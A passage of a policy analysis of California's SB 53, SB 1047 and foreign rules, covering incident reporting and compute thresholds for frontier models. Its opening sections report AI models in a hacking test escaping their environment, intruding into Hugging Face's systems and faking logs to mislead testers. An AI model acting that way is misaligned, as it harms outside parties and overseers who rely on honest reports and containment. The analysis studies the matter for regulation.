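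Researchers run tests of that kind, for example by giving a model a goal that it can reach only by switching off its own monitoring. Legislators had good reason not to require a report each time such a test produced the behaviour it was designed to elicit. A hacking test has a different purpose. As KQED summarised it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them "to leave the building".

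OpenAI could reply that hacking largely consists of getting past controls, so a hacking test encourages this behaviour. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the escape from the test environment but much less so for the faked logs, because a model can demonstrate hacking skill without misleading the people running the test.

*California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, makes the opposite mistake. Its summary of the deception clause leaves out both the exclusion and the condition about catastrophic risk, so a company relying on it would probably have concluded that it had to report the intrusion.

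The condition about risk is harder to apply. Models that attack another company without human direction, and evade their developer's control while doing so, have shown two of the three kinds of conduct that SB 53 associates with catastrophe. But these models were apparently after the answers to a test, and the known harm was limited. The law also does not specify a baseline for "increased" risk. A developer could get different answers by comparing the risk with that of its earlier models or with its own last assessment. The developer makes the first judgement, and has an interest in deciding that the condition is not met.

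Snow testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the state may have reached its view without knowing about the faked logs. The preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, refers to AI agents working "to defeat security protocols" at AI companies. This is close to the deception clause's language about subverting a developer's controls, but a preamble does not settle whether a particular event met the definition.

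### Which explanation holds

The officials' conclusion is sound for three of the four kinds of incident, because the harm requirement rules those out. It is open to challenge on the deception clause, which does not require death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED therefore went slightly too far in reporting that developers must report only incidents that cause one of these. The evaluation exclusion is a weaker explanation than the press coverage suggested, and the vague condition about increased risk gives OpenAI a better defence.

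The state's summary of the review of its AI safety laws, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and calls for wider incident reporting. The review also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, which could make the compute threshold matter less, but the summary presents this as a general reform and does not link it to the Hugging Face case. The summary therefore gives little support to another explanation, that the law's reliance on the compute threshold was to blame, or to the claim that the review found this.

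If SB 53 had no compute threshold and covered every general-purpose model, the intrusion would still have caused no injury and no billion-dollar loss, and the argument about the deception clause would be the same. If instead the compute threshold stayed at 10^26 but any unauthorised access to another company's systems counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion within 15 days of discovering it, assuming that at least one of the models was above the threshold. The compute threshold would be an obstacle to reporting only if all the models were below it, and even then it would not be the only one.

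### What officials said about the law's reach

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when the bill passed. Mission Local, which paraphrases part of the remark, takes it to refer to the threshold for reporting incidents. If so, Bauer-Kahan was probably right, since hardly any company would have had a catastrophe to report. If the remark was about compute, it conflicts with the Carnegie Endowment's account and with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

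Bauer-Kahan added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders have little means of checking whether a company has reported an incident, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean companies to report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is reasonable as a general rule, since a theft of OpenAI's customer records by criminals, for example, would have little to do with the dangers of frontier models and would fall under other laws on data breaches. But in this case the models themselves carried out the intrusion. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature justified incident reporting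 as a way to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and that reason fits this event well.

The state would not have learned much from a report, however. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must then review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the Governor or other agencies, but the Act does not let it order the company to fix anything. OpenAI's public account already contained more than a report must include. But OpenAI published that account voluntarily, and another company in the same position could have chosen not to.

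The state has other ways to learn about such events. On its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites the public to submit incident reports, so somebody at a hacked company could presumably file one. The summaries that large developers send the office about risks from internal use might also mention an incident. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the intrusion. Bonta could seek a fine if OpenAI broke its own published safety framework, whether or not the event was a critical safety incident.

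### The amendments OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had opposed the earlier bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after the Governor signed it.

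The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It described such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

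The Hugging Face intrusion appears to fit this description. The proposed wording sets no minimum number of injuries or dollars, and the word "could" would include attempts that fail. The amendment also covers models during training, so it might apply to models that have not yet passed 10^26 operations.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes OpenAI's request as going beyond reporting to require monitoring. But unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect and record an intrusion like this one and still not have to tell the state.

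OpenAI's wording would also miss some serious events. It would not clearly cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential data, or a model that deceived its developer for months but never left the company's own network.

Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra requirements could protect OpenAI from competition, because large companies can absorb the cost of monitoring staff and technology more easily than new ones. OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom a year earlier against putting such burdens on small companies. The objection is weaker while the law applies only above 10^26 operations, since few small companies train models on that scale. It would still matter to a heavily funded start-up in the lower category, whose current duties under SB 53 cost very little.

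OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In November the state's review still called for wider incident reporting. That month Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the intrusion?

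Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law. In September, while running for Congress, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion because an event could qualify under it in several ways.

OpenAI's most capable models would very probably have exceeded SB 1047's thresholds for compute and training cost. The cost threshold was $100 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

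The final text of the bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. To qualify, an event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a covered model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- the theft, escape or release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
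- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm

Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and other harms of comparable severity.

The intrusion fits two of the four descriptions. OpenAI had asked its models to pass a test, and they attacked a company that was not part of it, so they acted autonomously in a way nobody had requested. The test environment also failed to contain them, which was a failure of technical controls. The bill did not require an actual injury or deception, and its definition of an incident did not exclude evaluations.

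The last remaining condition would have been that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion revealed an existing danger without adding to it. But serious damage was surely more likely while the models had access to another company's systems than if they had stayed in the test environment. Wiener's claim is therefore probably right, although the bill's condition about increased risk was much like the one that makes SB 53's deception clause uncertain.

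It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that the bill's mandatory audits and safety duties could have helped to prevent such incidents. An auditor might have noticed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its tests. The bill also required developers such as OpenAI to be able to shut down models under their control, but that ability is of little use until the developer realises what its models are doing. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its tests.

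SB 1047's 72-hour deadline might not have given the state much earlier warning either, depending on when the clock started. If it had started when OpenAI made that connection, the report would have arrived at about the same time as the public announcement. But the clock would also have started once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, and OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. If what it saw in May met that standard, the Attorney General would have heard about the problem roughly two months before the public did.

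## What parameter counts and training compute measure and leave out

Under California's SB 53, a developer has to report an incident only if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the developer calculates that total itself. The law lists some kinds of computation to include but prescribes no method. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so two developers could do the same training and arrive at different totals.

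Counting parameters looks easier than measuring training compute, since anyone with a copy of a model's weights can do it. Several rules refer to the parameter count, but it is a poorer guide to what a model can do.

### Parameter counts in law

Under recital 98 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data through self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word. The 2023 US executive order set a minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters, and the European Commission's criteria for designating models include parameters, in both cases alongside other conditions.

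In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that a model's size alone is a poor guide to its ability. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests, including a broad set of exam questions in school and professional subjects, where it scored about 68% against Gopher's 60%. A legal threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher and missed Chinchilla.

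Parameter count and training compute can rank small models in opposite orders. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include estimates for eight unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The larger model has the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98 of the AI Act, but it falls below the 10^23 operations that the Commission now uses instead, which the smaller model exceeds.

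Some designs also make the parameter count ambiguous. A "mixture-of-experts" model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek could fairly report either number, though one is about eighteen times the other. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the number in use determines how much calculation each token requires.

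The Commission chose training compute over parameters because compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number. It based the 10^23 figure on the compute developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters. It changed the threshold to this figure after a public consultation because it decided that several of its earlier examples below 10^23 were research projects by non-commercial groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

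Compute does not measure generality either, so the Commission also looks at what the model produces. A model trained with 10^24 operations that only plays chess or forecasts the weather falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model because it does not generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with the same compute does generate text, but the Commission would still exclude it if it could do nothing else well. A model below 10^23 can, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

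### Two ways to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from how long the chips ran during training or from the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission accepts any method as long as, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is within 30% of the true figure.

The chip-time method multiplies the number of chips by training time, chip speed and utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train on NVIDIA A100 chips. The Commission rounds the A100's top speed to 3 × 10^14 operations a second and assumes the chips averaged half of that.

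200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is just above the threshold for a general-purpose model. If the chips had averaged 40% of their top speed, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^22, just below it.

For many language models, a developer can use the size of the model and its data instead:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how a model learns. To process one token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. The Commission's model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is:

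6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the upper-tier thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion and 170 trillion tokens, respectively.

This formula works only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 6 × 10^25 with all the parameters, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^24 with only those in use, well below it. The lower figure is the right one because idle parameters add no computation.

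The Commission's guidelines also treat every operation equally whatever its numerical precision, and SB 53 makes no distinction either. Chips can do arithmetic with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less exactly, in 8 bits, and many can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore report up to twice as many operations from the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less precise.

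The 30% margin matters most near a threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions, make its first estimate before the main training run, and keep checking the total afterwards. South Korea's safety guidelines also offer several methods, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists as theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. SB 53 has no equivalent guidance or margin of error.

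No government has set up a system for checking a developer's figure against data centre records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU, the UK and the revoked US order, and found that all three relied on self-reported figures from developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### What the EU and California include

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a very large data set. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that these estimates leave out test runs and everything the developer does to the model after pre-training. Developers used to use little compute in those later stages, but some now use a great deal for reinforcement learning. Legal counts are broader. The table compares the EU's count for the 10^25 threshold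 with SB 53's count for 10^26.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that is not public | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
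| Training a separate model that scores answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to produce all 100, since it needed the full set to find the best. But compute used in a failed data-generation experiment does not count if the developer discards the results. The Commission reasons that such experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. Without this exclusion, a provider might have to add the compute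 from much of its past research to the total for each new model.

For the 10^23 threshold, the EU counts only computation that directly changes the parameters. Computation used to generate private training data therefore counts when a provider checks whether its model has systemic risk, but not when it checks whether the model is general-purpose.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by a compute total that includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also interprets this total as cumulative. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model under SB 53, even though neither stage reaches 10^26 by itself. The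 EU's total also keeps rising after release, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's life cycle.

SB 53 does not settle how to count the computation used for reinforcement learning. Producing the model's attempts at a task can take more computation than the learning itself. The statute's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both, but a developer close to the threshold of 10^26 operations might argue that only the learning counts.

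The compute total also leaves out factors that affect danger but are not computation. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* mentions the content of the training data, the setting in which people use the model, and the developer's safety work. Cohere develops models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the point is hard to dispute. A developer that removes detailed virology papers from its training data may use almost as much compute as one that keeps them. How much this weakens compute as a predictor of risk is an empirical question.

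### When a company modifies another company's model

Many developers publish their models' weights, and other companies train these "open-weight" models further. Legislators then have to decide whether to count the original developer's compute toward the second company's total.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use compute as an indicator of such a change, so the company normally becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the company then has the upper tier's duties for the new version and must notify the Commission.

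The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a company might be exempt if it trained a small model on a set of documents, but not if it trained a large model on them.

If the original developer has not published its compute figure and the modifying company cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit for the modification at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. This is stricter than the normal rule. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company that knows the figure can use up to 2 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, six times as much as a company that does not know it. Companies planning large modifications therefore have a reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

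A relative limit can also leave nobody with the upper tier's duties for a model, unless the Commission designates it. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another company modifies it with 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it normally does not become a provider, and the first company's model stays below the threshold.

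The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently pass the one-third mark and describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the developer that trained a high-performance system is responsible for it, but responsibility can pass to a company that modifies it substantially, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. ZwillGen's examples include retraining at least a third of the parameters (the text has "retaining", apparently a slip), fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks, and changing the model's architecture. The share of parameters retrained is an odd measure of how much a model has changed. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every parameter very slightly in a few hours, while some methods leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of new ones for as long as the company likes. If officials applied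 the one-third example literally, they could catch a trivial change and miss a substantial one, though the other examples might cover the change they missed.

### The retailer and the start-up

Suppose two companies adapt an open-weight model that was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A retailer with $2 billion in annual revenue fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, using 10^22 operations. That would take about three days on 100 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that speed. A start-up with $40 million in revenue turns the same model into a software-writing agent, using 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. That would take nearly five months on 10,000 of the same chips.

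| Rule | Retailer (10^22) | Start-up (5 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: more than a third of the original compute, here 4 × 10^25 | No duties as a provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| California's vetoed SB 1047: at least 3 × 10^25 | No new covered model | New covered model |
| SB 53, if the original training counts | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| SB 53, if only the company's own compute counts | Not covered | Not covered |
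| South Korea: substantial modification | Unclear | Probably responsible |

*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) raises the same problem with real companies. Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, extensively. If the original training counts toward the compute threshold and the model is large enough, fine-tuning it for customer service could make Airbnb a frontier developer. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer products close to the frontier without any duties under SB 53. Curl adds that Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute went into Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure whether Airbnb was a frontier developer.

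Curl thinks the statute seems to require the cumulative count. That is right for deciding whether a model is a frontier model, but SB 53 defines the developer separately. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The retailer has used 10^22 operations, and the company that published the original model used the rest. On the most natural reading, the retailer's chatbot may be a frontier model, but the retailer is not a frontier developer.

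Excluding the retailer fits the legislators' stated purpose of regulating frontier AI development. It would be strange to require a shop to publish a framework on catastrophic risk because it had trained a chatbot on its returns policy. But the same reading also excludes the start-up, whose changes could have given the model considerable new abilities. Any risk assessment the original developer published could hardly have covered the start-up's later training.

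A prosecutor might answer that the start-up "used" the original compute by building on its results. The definition of a frontier developer gives this argument some support, because it refers back to the section that includes the original training run. But if a court accepted the argument, the retailer would be covered too, because the wording sets no minimum size for a modification.

Curl proposes counting all the compute that went into the model, but defining frontier developers as only those companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google, Microsoft and probably the start-up, but not Airbnb. Officials would still have to decide what counts as substantial, for example whether a bank with 300 machine-learning engineers qualifies. A minimum size for the modification itself would be easier to apply. SB 1047 had one, according to the California Assembly's analysis,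 but SB 53 does not.

Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition, though Curl writes that the department can update it. Until legislators act, any answer will have to come from a court or from the Attorney General's decisions about whom to pursue.

### Training on another model's outputs

A company can build on another model without using its weights. In distillation, it trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute, because the teacher's answers are better training material than most of the data the teacher was trained on.

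Suppose a teacher model has 200 billion parameters and took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens, then trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, since the teacher is not being trained, so the 5 trillion tokens take 2 × 10^24 operations. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23.

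Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student model's total is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the compute the teacher model used to generate the training text but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the text were already public, only the student's own 6 × 10^23 FLOP would count. Adding the teacher's training would bring the total to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student in the upper tier.

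There are good reasons not to add a teacher model's training compute to its students' totals. One teacher may have hundreds of students, including tiny ones that learned a single task from it, and counting its training in full would put all of them in the upper tier. AI-written text is also common on the internet, and the Commission notes that it may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer often could not tell which models had contributed to its training data, let alone how much compute each one took.

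New York tried another approach. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for that step cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The minimum cost would have excluded tiny student models without anyone having to add up the teacher's operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed the clause in March 2026, before it took effect, when it aligned the definition with California's.

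Curl warns that without such a rule a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and releasing only a smaller student. This is partly right. A developer whose teacher passed 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer, because the law covers anyone who has trained such a model, even if they never release it. The developer's safety framework would have to cover the teacher, including its use inside the company. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the developer could release it without a transparency report and would not have to report incidents involving it.

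The EU may handle this case better. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next, and it treats a provider's development work after the main training run as part of the same model. A student that a provider distils from its own systemic-risk model could therefore be part of that model, with the same duties, even though the student's own count is low. It is less clear whether this applies to a student trained from scratch in its own main training run, and it would not apply to a student that another company trained.

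### Computation when a model is in use

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by having it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and choose the best. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses a thousand times as many operations, but its training compute stays the same.

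*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to the computation a model uses when it runs. The American state laws and South Korea's decree also base their compute thresholds on training alone. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that can try repeatedly. These figures illustrate a possible gap, which no one has measured.

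Training compute leaves out the computation a model uses on tasks after training. This omission matters mainly for models below a training threshold. Above it, providers in the EU must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, which should include the effects of letting it reason for longer. In California, a large frontier developer must publish new risk summaries when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, although the developer decides what counts as substantial in its own framework. These duties don't apply to a model that stayed below the threshold in training, however much computation its developer later lets it use on a task.

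Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not work well. If the 100-billion-parameter model wrote a billion 1,000-token answers a day, it would use 2 × 10^23 operations daily and pass 10^25 in 50 days. A popular translation service could reach the same total without becoming any more capable, so the figure would mostly measure popularity. Developers also could not calculate it before training, so regulators would lose the early warning that training compute gives them.

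Computation per task comes closer to what Ansari describes, since it reflects how hard a model works on one problem. But customers often control it. A company could rent access to a modest model and run thousands of copies on a single problem, and the developer might see only many ordinary requests. To enforce a threshold on computation per task, someone would have to monitor how customers use a model, which Ansari notes is more intrusive than monitoring a training run.

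## How a fixed threshold goes out of date

When President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Legislators have since copied the number into new laws. But developers now spend more on training and buy faster chips, so ordinary models can cross the threshold. Some very capable models can also stay below it, because developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability.

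A threshold that covers too many models makes developers write risk frameworks and pay for audits for systems that pose no serious danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls this "a compliance tax". A threshold that covers too few leaves dangerous models outside the law. Because budgets grow as methods improve, a fixed threshold can make both errors in the same year.

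### How ordinary models cross the line

The company in the earlier example, whose 10,000 chips carry out about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, is well under the Californian threshold. If it replaces them with the same number of chips that are four times as fast, it will carry out 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days and cross the threshold without using more chips or training for longer. Its rivals will probably have bought the faster chips too.

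Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about 4.6-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from investment in the largest computing clusters, which has roughly tripled each year, and the rest comes from better chips and longer runs.

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to be above the 10^26 threshold, at about 4.6 × 10^26. A model then needed about 22% of Grok 3's compute to cross it. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold falls to about 5% of the largest run after one year and 1% after two. Only a few models in any year come close to the largest run, and a great many use a small fraction of its compute, so a fixed threshold comes to cover the range where most developers work.

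### How many models are above 10^25 and 10^26

For its forecast, Epoch projected the size of the largest training run, assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they had been in the past, and counted the models above each threshold. It varied its assumptions about how fast investment grows, how many models appear each year and how many come close to the largest.

| Scenario | Main assumption about investment | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
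|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Levels off once clusters already under construction are finished | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | Recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | Reaches about $1 trillion for the largest cluster | About 80 | 528 |

These totals cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and count each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, are a single entry. A regulator who counted every released version separately would get a higher total. The totals leave out more models at low thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable.

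Unlike a fixed threshold, a relative one would still cover only a small group of models in 2030 under the forecast's median scenario. About 11 models would use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run.

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 as of mid-2025, including models from the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral as well as from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 also met it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

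Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative. Nine of the 33 estimates are "high-precision", and eight models have no figure, only an argument that they must be large. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

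Estimating training compute from benchmark scores tends to overestimate it as training becomes more efficient, because a developer that gets a high score with little compute appears to have used a lot. Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because progress since the reference models would have inflated the result. Outside counts of models above a threshold are therefore likely to be too high, especially for the most efficient developers.

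The median forecast for 2027 may also be too high because it assumes that the largest runs keep growing at the historical rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on later-stage training of a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. According to the same analysis, GPT-6 would probably reverse this.

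The harm from catching too many models depends on the law. In the American states, a growing number of developers above 10^26 but below the $500 million revenue line would have few duties. In the EU, every company that passes 10^25 takes on the upper tier's duties unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

### How capable models end up below it

Researchers call a fall in the compute needed for a given ability an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, though much of it may come from better training data. If the need falls by a factor of *a* each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take this many after *t* years:

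compute needed = C ÷ a^t

If *a* is 3, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. California chose 10^26 as SB 53's threshold in September 2025. At that rate, by September 2027 a developer could match the weakest model the legislators meant to cover using about a ninth of the compute, and would have no duties under the law for the new model.

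The formula doesn't show who benefits. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute later developers need to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. This kind matters most for a legal threshold because the followers may be numerous and less careful than the leader.

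### How fast efficiency improves

A widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *a* about 2.7, within a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, a factor of two to six per year, and also cites a 2024 study.

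*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the halving time of about eight months alongside similar figures, a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a third estimate of around threefold. Their agreement is weak evidence because the third estimate is based on the price of running open models, not the cost of training them.

More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year once later-stage training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. For each level of a general test index, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached it with the least compute at the time. Averaging the slopes of these lines gives about 60-fold a year, while the median slope gives 16-fold.

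| Yearly factor (*a*) | Basis | Compute for a 10^26 ability after two years | Time until that ability takes only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2024 study of 231 models | 1.4 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| 3 | Round figure used above | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

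The last row is hard to believe over two years. It implies that a training run of fewer than 10^23 operations, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose, could match a 10^26 model. Ho doubts even tenfold progress a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs have a lot in common.

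Better training data, including text that a stronger model writes for a weaker one to learn from, may explain part of the discrepancy. Some of the measured gain may also come from methods that help more in larger training runs. In an experiment Ho cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

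If gains depend on scale in this way, *a* varies with scale, and the formula could be wrong in either direction. A rate measured on small models may not hold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers may also have to train at a large scale to get the full benefit of a new method, which would help keep the strongest models above a threshold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to today's models is a long extrapolation.

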